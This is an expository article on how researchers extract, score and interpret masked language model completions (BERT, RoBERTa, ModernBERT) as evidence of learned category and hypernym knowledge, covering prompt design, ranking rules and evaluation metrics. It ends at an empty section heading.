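# Masked language model completions as evidence of what models have learned about categories

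## Masked language models and the relations between categories

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to fill gaps in text using the words on both sides. The best-known examples are BERT, which a team at Google published in 2018, and RoBERTa, a retrained version that Facebook and the University of Washington released a year later. Given a prompt such as "A robin is a ___", the model assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary, and the most probable items are its completions. If "bird" ranks first, this suggests that the model has learned that robins are birds. Researchers have used completions since about 2019 to study what such models learn about categories, but they disagree about how much a correct completion proves.

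### Training on missing words

Wilson Taylor proposed the cloze test in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. An examiner deletes words from a passage and readers try to restore them. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) turned the test into a training method, so a good score means something different for the model than for a person. People take a cloze test using language they learned elsewhere, but BERT learned by completing billions of cloze items, and "A robin is a ___" is another item of the same kind.

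Before training, a program splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Common words have their own tokens, but other words are split. Devlin and colleagues give the example of "flightless", which becomes "flight" and "less". Each mask stands for one token, so BERT cannot fill a single mask with "flightless".

The program then picks 15% of the token positions at random. For example, it might pick "hairy" in the sentence "my dog is hairy". It replaces "hairy" with a special mask token 80% of the time and with a random token 10% of the time, which might give "my dog is apple". It leaves the word unchanged the other 10% of the time. The model has to predict "hairy" in every case. The program doesn't always use the mask token because that token never appears when people later adapt the model to other tasks, and a model that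 had only made predictions at masks might do little with ordinary words.

Next the network computes a vector (a list of numbers, 768 in the smaller BERT) for every position in the sentence. It starts by adding a stored vector for the token to another for the token's place in the sequence. A stack of layers then revises the result, 12 in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger. Each layer updates the vector at each position using the vectors at all the others, on both sides. In "A ___ laid three eggs in the hedge", the useful words all come after the gap, so a left-to-right model such as GPT could use only "A" to fill it.

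Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, set out the remaining steps. The model takes the final vector h at the masked position and multiplies it by the stored vector e_v of each token v in the vocabulary. That gives one score per token, s_v = h · e_v. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v | context) = exp(s_v) / Σ_u exp(s_u)

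The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the vocabulary held only "bird", "animal" and "hammer", with scores of 5, 4 and 1, the softmax would give them probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%.

The training loss at a gap is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave the original token, so the loss grows as P falls. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the weights of the whole network to reduce the average loss over the chosen 15% of tokens.

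That loss trains the model to estimate which word a writer would have put in the gap, whether or not the word makes the sentence true. Facts about robins affect these estimates only to the extent that writers state them, and few writers have any reason to point out that a robin is an animal. The probabilities must also sum to 100%. In the toy example, "animal" gets 27% although it is correct, because "bird" gets most of the probability. A low probability therefore does not mean that the model has learned that a completion is false. Since each score is a product with the token's stored vector, two tokens with nearly the same vector will get nearly the same score in any sentence. If training has left the vectors for "bird" and "pigeon" close together, a context that favors one will tend to favor the other, even where only one of them makes the sentence true.

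### BERT, RoBERTa and their successors

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on 800 million words from the BooksCorpus and 2.5 billion words from English Wikipedia. They kept Wikipedia's running text and dropped its lists, tables and headers, so a page consisting of a list of birds would have contributed almost nothing. They also trained BERT on next-sentence prediction, which meant classifying whether the second of two stretches of text followed the first in the original document. It did in half of the training examples.

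Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, concluded that BERT was badly undertrained. They kept the design of the larger BERT and the masked-word objective but changed most of the rest. They trained RoBERTa on ten times as much text, adding news, web pages and story-like material to the original books and Wikipedia. Its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens built from bytes, which can encode any string. They dropped next-sentence prediction after finding in tests that this did no harm. They also used a new masking pattern each time a sequence appeared in training, whereas BERT's data was masked in advance and each sequence appeared with the same masks about four times.

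RoBERTa differs from BERT in so many ways that a difference between their completions for "robin" does not show which change caused it. Liu and colleagues did separate the effects of some of these changes. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the larger BERT scored 86.6. RoBERTa scored 89.0 when trained on roughly the same text as BERT, and 90.2 with extra text and longer training. The other changes to training therefore raised the score more than the extra text and longer training did. The same may not hold for category completions.

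Masked models are no longer the main line of language modeling, but in 2026 they still do much of the routine work of search and document classification, as *moBERTo* (2026) notes. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, brought the design up to date with ModernBERT, and Lac and Wu (2026), in *NeoMME*, list EuroBERT and mmBERT as further updates and cite matched experiments in which masked models beat next-word predictors at classification and retrieval and lose to them at generation. Filling masks has also come back as a way to write text: Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter "diffusion" model that learns with anything from none to all of the tokens masked, and generates by starting from a block of masks and keeping its most confident predictions. (Some diffusion models do without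 masks. DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens, according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026).)

| | BERT | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2024 |
| Training text | 16 GB: books and Wikipedia | Over 160 GB: the same plus news, web pages and stories | 2 trillion tokens, mostly English: web pages, code, scientific writing |
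| Vocabulary | About 30,000 tokens | About 50,000 tokens | 50,368 tokens |
| Masking | 15% of tokens, patterns prepared in advance | Fresh pattern each time | 30% of tokens |
| Next-sentence prediction | Yes | No | No |

### Robin, bird, animal

Linguists have names for the relations between category words. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) defines a hypernym as the more general word and a hyponym as the more specific one, so "bird" is a hypernym of "robin", and "robin" is a hyponym of "bird". It defines co-hyponyms as members of the same category, so "robin" and "hawk" are co-hyponyms.

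The is-a relation is directional, since every robin is a bird but most birds are not robins. It is also transitive, so anyone who knows that a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal can infer that a robin is an animal. Members of a category generally inherit its properties. Birds have feathers, for example, so robins have feathers. Categories do not inherit the properties of their members in the same way, as robins have red breasts but birds in general don't. Some properties of a category also have exceptions among its members, such as penguins, which are birds but don't fly. Anyone reasoning from a category to its members therefore has to treat "has feathers" and "flies" differently.

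People judge some birds to be better examples of the category than others, although in a strict hierarchy a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found in 1975 that people rated the robin the best example of a bird and the penguin among the worst, with ravens and parrots in between.

Other relations connect the same words, and they are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. A wing is part of a bird, so the pair is an example of the part-of relation. But a table can naturally be described as both a kind of furniture and part of the furniture. Cao and colleagues collect several findings of this sort. When Chaffin and Clark asked people in 1984 to sort 31 word pairs by relation, the sorters found contrasts such as opposites the easiest to separate, and put is-a pairs in the same cluster as pairs of similar words. In HyperLex, a collection of 2,616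 word pairs, raters scored how well each pair fitted the is-a relation, and they gave synonyms nearly the same scores as true is-a pairs when the two words were close together in the hierarchy. In 2017, Shwartz and colleagues tested many statistical methods that compare words by the contexts they appear in, and found that opposites were the hardest pairs to tell from is-a pairs. A model that learns from words in context could well have the same difficulty.

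### Two answer keys

Researchers need a list of correct answers to mark completions right or wrong. Many use WordNet, a dictionary lexicographers built by hand that arranges word senses in an is-a hierarchy. WordNet separates the animal sense of "bat" from the sense of a bat used to hit a ball, and it links "robin" to "bird" and "animal" through intermediate categories such as "thrush" and "vertebrate".

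Researchers can instead ask people to name members of a category. The resulting lists, called category norms, record how many people named each member. As Cao and colleagues recount, Cohen and colleagues collected the first set in 1957, giving participants 30 seconds for each of 43 categories. Battig and Montague extended the list to 56 categories in 1969, and a 2004 update has 70.

The two keys disagree because they record different things. WordNet includes obscure warblers that people are unlikely to name in half a minute. It doesn't record whether a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, while the counts in the norms at least show which of them comes to mind more often. The norms also contain categories that aren't based on is-a relations, such as "part of building" in the 2004 set, whose members include "window", "door" and "roof".

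The disagreement between the norms and WordNet that affects scores most directly is over how general a category can be. The norms pair "robin" only with "bird", while WordNet also accepts "vertebrate" and "animal". A model that completes "A robin is a ___" with "vertebrate" is therefore right by one answer key and wrong by the other. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) took their category names from the norms and looked up extra members in WordNet. They warn that a model can be marked wrong for valid hypernyms. WordNet seems the better key for testing whether a completion is true, while the norms are the obvious choice for testing whether a model answers as people do, provided that unsuitable entries such as "window" and "door" are removed first.

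### What "bird" could be evidence of

Suppose the model does put "bird" first. The weakest explanation is that the model associates "robin" with "bird", whatever the relation between them. To show this, it would be enough to find that "bird" gets a higher probability when the prompt contains "robin" than when it contains "hammer". To test whether "is a" affects the prediction, Ravichander and colleagues also gave BERT the prompt "robin ___", without those words. If "bird" does as well there as in the full sentence, "is a" contributes nothing to the prediction.

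The claim that a model has relation knowledge is stronger, because it means the model distinguishes is-a from part-of, opposite-of and other relations. An unrelated word such as "hammer" is too easy an alternative for testing this. "Nest", "wing" and "hawk" are all associated with robins, so the model should rank "bird" above them after "A robin is a" but not after "A robin has a". The hardest alternatives to rule out are co-hyponyms, words for other members of the same category. "A robin is a hawk" is false, but it is grammatical and on topic. The test should also check direction, since a model that has merely linked the two words might complete "A bird is a ___" with "robin".

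A model could pass all of these tests from memory. Wikipedia contains sentences saying that a robin is a bird, and a network that has stored enough of them will complete similar sentences correctly for any common species. Systematic knowledge, the strongest of the three claims, means that the model applies what it has learned about a category beyond the cases it has read. Ravichander and colleagues set two requirements for this. A model that has learned a fact should use it correctly in different contexts, completing "Robins are ___" as well as "A robin is a ___", and a model with a competence should extend it to new items. The hierarchy also requires inference. From "a robin is a bird" and "birds have feathers", the model should infer that robins have feathers, and from a sentence introducing an invented species of bird, it should infer what that species probably has. The evidence has to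 come from cases where the model could not have copied the answer. Failing such a test does not refute the weaker claims, since a model that makes mistakes with plurals may still distinguish is-a from part-of in the singular.

Some uses of masked language models don't require the strongest claim about what the models have learned. Ravichander and colleagues distinguish an "instrumentative" perspective, which treats the model as a tool for storing facts or mining them from text, from an "agentive" one, which treats it as an agent whose competence is itself the object of study. Someone compiling a database of is-a pairs is using the model as a tool, so consistency across wordings is useful but not necessary. If plural prompts produce poor completions, they can use only singular ones, and if one wording out of fifty works best, they can use only that one.

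The same shortcuts are a problem for anyone who wants to say that BERT understands what a bird is. An ability that disappears when the noun is made plural is hard to call understanding. Searching for a good prompt also becomes suspect because, as Ravichander and colleagues point out, a well-chosen template may contribute so much to the answer that one can no longer tell whether the model has grasped the relation or only matched the pattern. They justify the stricter standard by saying that AI agents should ideally reason as humans do. This is the weakest part of their argument, because it assumes that people answer such questions consistently, which can be tested.

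## How completions are extracted, scored and ranked

Each step from a prompt to a ranked list of completions involves choices, so two researchers using the same copy of BERT can get different results.

### Preparing the sentence

A single mask can only produce a single token, so most researchers leave out categories with longer names. Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, kept 863 words from the category norms of 1969, belonging to 25 categories whose names are single tokens in BERT's vocabulary. Such names are much less common for technical categories than for everyday ones. Jain and Espinosa Anke (2022), in *Distilling Hypernymy Relations from Language Models*, used language models to build taxonomies, which are is-a hierarchies of the terms in a field. About 60% of their food terms had a single-token hypernym, but only 30% of their environmental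 terms did. With one mask, a model can't produce the correct hypernym for the other terms, whatever it has learned. BERT also splits many of the plurals of Hanna and Mareček's category names into several tokens, so they used only singular prompts.

RoBERTa's tokens usually include the space before a word, so "bird" as a separate word and "bird" at the end of a longer word are different tokens with different probabilities. A program that looks up "bird" without the space gets the wrong probability without any warning.

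The text after the gap also affects the completion. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) adapted psycholinguistic experiments into tests for BERT, and put a full stop after each gap, followed by the special token that marks the end of BERT's input. Without the full stop, "A robin is a ___" could be the start of "A robin is a small bird", and "small" would be a sensible completion. The full stop makes a noun more likely. It also helps prevent the model from filling the gap with a full stop, which Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, describes as more likely when the end marker comes directly after the gap. Cao and colleagues put nothing after the gap in any of their prompts, because they also tested left-to-right models, which cannot use a full stop that comes later. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it probably gives BERT a harder task than Ettinger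 did.

### "A" or "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the next word, so the article in a prompt shows whether the completion should start with a vowel sound. Ettinger found that BERT used this clue with few mistakes. Changing only the article in a prompt about hammers changed all five of the larger BERT's completions. It completed "A hammer is a ___" with "hammer", "tool", "weapon", "nail" and "device", and "A hammer is an ___" with "object", "instrument", "axe", "implement" and "explosive".

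Ravichander and colleagues chose the article to fit the expected answer, so their prompt for "moth", where the answer was "insect", was "A moth is an ___". Cao and colleagues object that one then can't tell how much the article contributes to a correct answer. If the candidates are "bird", "fish", "tree" and "insect", a model that has learned nothing about moths can still choose "insect", because it is the only candidate that fits after "an".

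Hanna and Mareček wrote "a" before the gap for every word, so the article doesn't reveal the answer. But this makes "animal" and "instrument" very hard to produce because they take "an", and BERT failed to guess either. A researcher could instead drop every category whose name begins with a vowel. That would be fair to the remaining words, but it would remove "animal", "insect", "instrument" and "object". Without "animal", few categories broader than "bird" would be left to test.

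Cao and colleagues ran each prompt with both articles and added the two sets of probabilities together, weighting them by how often "a" and "an" occur in a large corpus of American English. They never chose an article with the answer in view, so their method leaks nothing. Its weakness is that the weights are the same for every word. By the rules of probability, the combined figure for "insect" should be

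P(insect | moth) = P(a | moth) · P(insect | moth, a) + P(an | moth) · P(insect | moth, an)

where P(an | moth) is the chance that "an" follows "A moth is". That chance ought to be high, since "insect" is such a natural way to go on, whereas "an" is much rarer than "a" in English as a whole. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the corpus weights are .85 for "a" and .15 for "an". If "insect" has a probability of .50 after "an" and zero after "a", it ends up with .075. "Butterfly", with only .10 after "a" and zero after "an", ends up with .085 and ranks higher. Merging is probably the fairest of these methods, but it still counts against answers that begin with a vowel.

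Hanna and Mareček also tried an unweighted average of three prompts, ending in "a ___", "an ___" and "a type of ___". The third gives no hint of the answer's first letter, so it works as a tiebreaker. When only the category names in the norms counted as correct, the average did no better than "a ___" alone (38.2% against 38.7%). When any WordNet hypernym also counted, the average did clearly better (53.0% against 46.6%), because averaging led BERT to produce words like "animal" and "instrument", which were often correct but weren't the names in the norms. The article in the prompt therefore seems to do more harm when other hypernyms are accepted.

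### Choosing which words compete

An open ranking includes every token in the vocabulary, while a closed ranking includes only a fixed list of candidates. Jain and Espinosa Anke call their closed version RestrictMLM and define it as

f(p, t, T) = P(___ | τ_p(t, ___)) · T

Here t is a term such as "trout" and p is a choice of wording. The function τ_p combines them into a prompt, such as "trout is a type of ___", and P is the resulting list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. T is a list of the same length, with a 1 for each allowed answer and a 0 for every other token. Multiplying the two lists position by position removes the tokens that aren't allowed and keeps the others in the same order. Dividing the remaining values by their sum makes them add up to 1 again.

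Restricting the model to a fixed list of candidate words usually raises scores, because it removes wrong answers. Jain and Espinosa Anke report F-scores, which combine precision (the share of proposed is-a links that are correct) with recall (the share of correct links that the model proposed). On a taxonomy of equipment, restriction raised the smaller BERT's score from 29.4 to 38.3 but lowered the smaller RoBERTa's from 26.3 to 0.0. That drop should be impossible, because a word that ranks first among 50,000 tokens also ranks first in any shorter list that contains it. Jain and Espinosa Anke do not explain it. A likely cause is that their list held the versions of the words without the leading space, in which case the zero reflects a lookup error and is not evidence of what RoBERTa has learned about equipment.

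A closed ranking shows less than an open one because it shows only which of the listed words the model rates as most probable, and all of them may be improbable. Random guessing also succeeds more often on a short list, 50% of the time with two candidates and 4% with 25.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a subtler problem with closed lists, using GPT-2 and GPT-3. A model spreads its probability over every way of expressing an answer, but the list usually contains only one of them. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranks "Canada" below "USA" but above "U.S. of A.". The same could happen with category names. If the list for "A poodle is a ___" contains "canine" and "cat", "canine" may score lower than "cat" because most of the probability for that answer has gone to "dog", which isn't on the list.

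*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a way to measure this competition. For each listed answer ℓ, let G_ℓ be the set of all expressions that mean the same, including ℓ itself. The total competition is then

Σ_ℓ [P(G_ℓ | x) − P(ℓ | x)]

where x is the prompt. In practice nobody can list every synonym, but the paper also offers a simple safety check. If the probability of everything outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two answers on the list, no amount of competition could have changed the winner.

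Many researchers also remove the subject from the ranking, because BERT often completes "A daisy is a ___" with "daisy", which is true but uninformative. With such repeats removed, Hanna and Mareček's score for "A(n) x is a ___" rose from 30.3% to 38.7%, and their score for "A(n) x is a type of ___" rose from 16.2% to 31.4%. "My favorite ___ is x" stayed at 35.7%, so the rule changed which prompt scored best. Removing repeats is reasonable when testing which category BERT connects with a word, but not when testing whether BERT responds to "is a" as a request for a category.

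Researchers who use several prompts can average the results before or after scoring. Hanna and Mareček averaged the probabilities and then ranked the words once. Cao and colleagues ranked and scored each prompt separately, apart from merging the two grammatical articles, and then averaged the scores. If the correct answer is "bird", and one prompt out of three gives it a very high probability while the others narrowly favor "man" and "hunter", averaging the probabilities may put "bird" first and earn a full score, while averaging the scores gives a third. Averaging probabilities is better for finding the best answer the model can give, while averaging scores is better for measuring how the model does on an ordinary prompt.

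### Correcting for common words

Some words are probable in a gap whatever the subject is. "Man" fits naturally after "is a" in a great many sentences, so a high probability for "man" may have little to do with the subject. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, developed a correction for this while studying gender stereotypes in BERT. They took the probability of "he" in "___ is a programmer", then masked "programmer" as well and took the probability of "he" in "___ is a ___". The logarithm of the first divided by the second shows how far "programmer" raises or lowers the probability of "he". For categories, the score is

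log [P(bird | A penguin is a ___) / P(bird | A ___ is a ___)]

The score is positive if the word "penguin" makes "bird" more likely, and negative if it makes it less likely.

Kurita and colleagues tested the method on five associations that psychologists had studied in people, such as flowers with pleasant words and men with careers. The log ratio found significant associations in BERT for all five, while an older test, which measures the similarity between words' vectors, found none. This is good evidence that the ratio picks up associations, though none of the five was an is-a relation. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) applied the ratio to everyday objects.

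Longer names make the neutral prompt harder to construct. For "kindergarten teacher", *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) masks each part separately, so the neutral prompt becomes "___ is a ___ ___". The number of masks reveals the length of the missing phrase, and subjects of different lengths have different neutral prompts. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* instead scores a single token of a longer name, such as "curtain" for "shower curtain" and "living" for "living room". Masking every part did not improve its results.

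Holtzman and colleagues use nearly the same ratio to deal with competition between synonyms. If "canine" is a rare word everywhere, dividing by its probability in a neutral prompt corrects for its rarity. They found that the neutral prompt has to resemble the real one, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 give erratic probabilities for an answer with no context. For a question about causes, their neutral prompt was the single word "because". For category prompts, the neutral prompt "A ___ is a ___" follows the same principle.

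The correction often helps, but not always. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered accuracy on the easy part of ARC, another set of science questions, from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues also ranked answers by the neutral prompt alone, to check whether the question mattered. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the smallest GPT-3 they tested got 62.2% right without the passage or the question and 58.5% with them. The same check would be easy to run on category prompts. If "A ___ is a ___" already puts "bird" above "fish", a correct answer for "robin" is weak evidence that the model has learned that robins are birds.

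The ratio has two limitations for studying categories. First, it estimates pointwise mutual information, a measure of how strongly two words are associated, so a high value is evidence that the words are related but doesn't identify how. Second, it tends to be higher for rare words. A token whose probability rises from one in a hundred million to one in a million gets a ratio of 100, although it is still a very unlikely answer. Many such tokens could rank near the top if the whole vocabulary were scored this way, so the correction works better with a closed list.

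### One penguin, three winners

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to three completions of "A penguin is a ___" and of the neutral prompt:

| | man | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A penguin is a ___" | .20 | .10 | .06 |
| "A ___ is a ___" | .10 | .01 | .002 |
| Share within the closed list {bird, fish} | not listed | .625 | .375 |
| Log ratio | 0.69 | 2.30 | 3.40 |

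The open ranking puts "man" first. The closed list puts "bird" first, with .10 / .16 = .625 of the listed probability. The log ratio puts "fish" first, because the word "penguin" makes "fish" 30 times as likely, "bird" 10 times as likely and "man" twice as likely.

These rankings come from the same model, but each measures something different. "Man" is the most probable completion, "bird" is more probable than "fish", and "fish" is the word whose probability "penguin" raises most. Texts about penguins often mention fish because penguins eat them, and a measure of association can pick that up, so the last result needn't reflect a mistake about zoology.

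The closed list gives the right answer only because it leaves out "man". It also fails the check for competition between synonyms. The listed words have .16 of the probability, leaving .84 for all other words, and the gap between "bird" and "fish" is only .04, so synonyms for either word could have decided the result.

A claim about what a model has learned should therefore specify the scoring rule. "The model has learned that penguins are birds" is too vague to test with these numbers, but "the model gives 'bird' a higher probability than 'fish' after 'A penguin is a'" is precise and true. A study that uses a corrected or restricted score should at least publish the open ranking too, so that readers can see what the rule removed.

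### Answers of more than one token

For an answer such as "flightless bird", a researcher can write out the whole sentence and score it. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, do this with the pseudo-log-likelihood. They mask one token at a time, note the log probability the model gives to the true token, and add up the results:

PLL(W) = Σ_t log P(w_t | W without w_t)

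W is the sentence and w_t is its token at position t. The sum runs over every token, so the score for "A penguin is a bird" includes the probability of "penguin" given "bird" as well as the reverse. The score is called "pseudo" because the model predicts each token from all the others, so the probabilities do not multiply to the actual probability of the sentence. Salazar and colleagues also warn that per-token averages of these scores are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, and BERT's differs from RoBERTa's. Averaging per word reduces the problem.

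To find a term's hypernym this way, Jain and Espinosa Anke put the term in a sentence with each other term in the taxonomy and chose the highest-scoring sentence. Their food taxonomy has 1,556 terms, which makes about 2.4 million sentences, and a masked model has to process each sentence once per token.

The score has a serious bias in favor of words that the tokenizer splits into predictable pieces. When BERT predicts either piece of "flightless" ("flight" or "less"), the other is visible, so both predictions are easy even if the whole word is a surprise in that sentence. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, demonstrate this with "souvenir", which BERT splits into three pieces, and with "carnivore", a category name. Samuel gives a more extreme case from DeBERTa, a masked model from 2020, which splits "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" into nine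 pieces and gives it a score about seven orders of magnitude higher than "super".

Kauf and Ivanova correct the bias by masking the later pieces of a word along with the piece the model is predicting:

PLL_l2r(S) = Σ_w Σ_t log P(s_w,t | S without s_w,t and the later pieces of word w)

Kauf and Ivanova score a word that is split into pieces by having the model predict the pieces from left to right. For "flightless", the model first predicts "flight" with both pieces masked, then predicts "less" with "flight" visible. The rest of the sentence stays visible throughout. They also tried masking every piece of the word for each prediction, but this penalized split words too heavily.

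They checked the correction in several ways. Longer sentences should on average be less probable, but the original formula gave higher scores to the longer sentences in their main test set. The correction reversed this and brought the scores closer to word frequency and to GPT-2's sentence probabilities. On BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, it raised the smaller RoBERTa's accuracy from 85.4% to 86.7%. The gain is small because the sentences in each pair are nearly identical. Candidate categories such as "bird" and "carnivore" differ more in how BERT splits them into tokens, so the choice of formula could matter more for them.

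The bias may help explain a result from Jain and Espinosa Anke, who used the original formula. On the equipment taxonomy, the larger BERT scored 37.8 with a single mask and a closed list, but only 15.1 with sentence scores. More than half of the terms in that taxonomy have hypernyms of several tokens, so sentence scoring should have had the advantage. GPT-2, whose sentence probabilities don't have this bias, scored 37.7. The explanation is untested, but running the corrected formula on the same taxonomy would show whether it is right.

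Kauf and Ivanova's correction applies only within a word, so in "guinea pig" the model still predicts "guinea" with "pig" unmasked. Samuel's version masks the next two tokens whether or not they belong to the same word, so it also covers short phrases. Neither method removes the effect of synonyms. Kauf and Ivanova note that "laptop" still competes with "computer" for probability.

Samuel also shows how a masked model can write an answer whose length isn't fixed in advance. The method puts three masks after the prompt, followed by the end marker, and keeps only the prediction for the first mask. It writes that token into the text, adds a new mask at the end and repeats. The two extra masks are meant to keep the model from ending the sentence at once. Samuel uses two because DeBERTa learned to fill gaps of up to three tokens. "A penguin is a" could then continue with "flight", "less" and "bird".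 Generation is slow because the model has to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Samuel tested the method on tasks such as translation and question answering, so how well it works for category names is still unknown.

### From rankings to scores

Precision at k, or P@k, is the share of the top k completions that are correct. Where each prompt has one expected answer, many authors instead count how often that answer appears among the top k. Some also call this precision at k, while Ettinger calls it accuracy at k. The two measures are equal when k is 1 but can be very different otherwise. For example, the larger BERT completed "A daisy is a ___" with "daisy", "rose", "flower", "berry" and "tree". If the expected answer is "flower", accuracy at 5 is 100% because the list includes it, but precision at 5 is 20% because only one of the five completions is correct.

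The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, gives partial credit for near misses:

MRR = (1/N) Σ_i 1/rank_i

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank_i over all N prompts, where rank_i is the position of the correct answer for prompt i. "Flower" is third, so it scores 1/3, or 1/2 if "daisy" is excluded from the ranking. Hanna and Mareček give a score of zero to any correct answer ranked below fifth.

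They also define a P@k based on WordNet. A completion counts as correct if WordNet lists it anywhere above the subject in the hierarchy, or if it is the category name in the norms. They added the second condition because WordNet doesn't list "boat" as a hypernym of "yacht". For "A(n) x is a ___", with repeats of the subject allowed, the WordNet score is 36.2% for the top completion and 22.0% for the top five. The second figure is the share of the five completions that are correct, not how often BERT finds at least one hypernym in five attempts. A word may have only a few hypernyms that people actually use, in which case most of the five completions will be wrong.

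Neither answer key includes every correct answer. Given the prompt "a ___, such as a(n) x", BERT answered "felony" for "embezzlement", which counted as wrong under the norms. Hanna and Mareček checked 100 of the supposed errors for this prompt by hand and judged 35 correct, which would raise the prompt's P@1 from about 48% to 66%. This correction is larger than many of the differences that studies report between prompts and between models.

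Cao and colleagues point out another problem with single answers. "Orange" is both a fruit and a color, and Hanna and Mareček's data lists it once with each. Only one word can come first, so even a perfect model scores 50% on the pair. Cao and colleagues instead collect all the correct answers for a word w into a set Y and calculate two scores. Soundness is the share of prompts for which the top completion belongs to the set:

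S(w) = (1/|P|) Σ_p [top completion for prompt p is in Y]

|P| is the number of prompts, and the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Completeness measures how much of the set the model finds:

C(w) = (1/|P|) Σ_p (correct words among the top k) / |Y|

Here k is the size of the set, or the length of the list of responses if that is shorter. Both scores are averages over all the words. After Cao and colleagues added hypernyms from WordNet, the sets for is-a prompts held about nine words on average. That makes a high soundness score easier to get than a high ordinary P@1, so the two aren't comparable. High completeness is much harder, since for a set of nine, a model must rank all nine above every other word to get full marks.

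None of these measures shows whether a wrong answer was a hammer or a hawk. For that, Cao and colleagues define distinguishability. For a prompt about relation r, they find the average position of the words that stand in relation r to the subject, and subtract it from the average position of the words that stand in some other relation s:

D(r, s) = max(δ(r, s) − δ(r, r), 0)

Each δ is an average position on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0 at the top of the list. Given "A wall is a part of a ___", a model should rank "building" and "house" above "arch", which is a part of a wall, and "partition", which is a more general word for a wall. If it does, D is positive. D is the most direct measure of relation knowledge. Cao and colleagues also compare the order of a model's completions with the order of people's answers. Half of their prototypicality score depends on whether the two lists have the same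 first word, and half on how many changes it takes to turn one list into the other.

### Comparing completions across prompts

A single score for thousands of completions doesn't show what the wrong answers have in common. *KnowledgeVIS* (Coscia and Endert, 2024) presents a program for looking at the completions themselves. The user writes a sentence with a gap, lists subjects to insert, such as "robin", "penguin" and "trout", and chooses how many completions to retrieve. The program can run BERT, RoBERTa and several related models.

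It displays the results in three ways. The first is a heat map with a row for each completion and a column for each prompt, where darker cells mean higher probabilities. The second lists the completions for each prompt in parallel columns and draws lines between repeated words, so the user can follow "bird" from second place in one column to ninth in another. The third is a scatter plot in which each prompt is a fixed point and each completion lies closer to the prompts that make it more probable.

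The program also has filters for completions that all the prompts share and for those that only one prompt produces. These help separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the sentence's wording, which Kurita and colleagues do more formally with a ratio. For example, "man" probably comes from the wording if it appears for robins, penguins and trout, while "fish" comes from the subjects if it appears only for trout and penguins.

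When Coscia and Endert changed "short" to "long" in a question about treatment, the completions from PubMedBERT, a model trained on medical articles, went from words like "safe" and "convenient" to words like "expensive" and "dangerous". The shift persisted when they changed other parts of the sentence. A table of accuracy scores would not have shown that one word had so much effect.

The displays can also mislead. Coscia and Endert acknowledge that the heat map's default logarithmic color scale makes patterns among improbable words stand out more than they should. A blank cell means only that the word was not in the top k for that prompt, so its probability may be just below that of a word that was. The program groups completions by their distance in WordNet and labels each group with the most specific hypernym its members share. A cluster labeled "animal" therefore reflects WordNet's hierarchy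 and is not evidence that the model has one.

### Asking in words instead

A researcher could also ask a model that can answer questions whether a penguin is a bird, instead of reading the probabilities of its completions. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether the two methods give the same results. They used three sizes of Flan-T5, which was trained to fill gaps in text and then to follow instructions, and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

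In the simplest of the four experiments, the direct method was to give the model a sentence without its last word, such as "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large ___", and read the probability of "wings". The indirect method was to put the same sentence inside a question about which word was most likely to come next. A model that understood the question perfectly would give "wings" the same probability both times. In the second experiment, the models chose between a plausible and an implausible ending, as in "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The other two experiments tested grammar, one by having the models judge sentences one at a time and the other by showing them a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence together.

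Reading the probabilities gave better results in nearly every case. Exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5 on the word prediction task. The two methods also agreed less as the question moved further from simple word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, because the model may have failed to understand or carry out the request. They tried only three forms of question, gave no worked examples in the prompts and tested no chat models, so the size of the gap may be quite different for the models people use in 2026, but their conclusion doesn't depend on that size.

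The same distinction applies to prompts for masked models. "A robin is a ___" only requires the model to continue a sentence about robins. Cao and colleagues also use prompts such as "the word bird has a more general meaning than the word ___", which is a sentence about words, and a model could fail on it and still complete ordinary sentences about birds correctly. Masked models such as BERT and RoBERTa have the practical advantage of being free to download, so anyone can read the probability of every token in the vocabulary and check a published ranking under a different rule. By contrast, Hu and Levy report that OpenAI withdrew access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

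## Small controlled tests taken from psychology experiments

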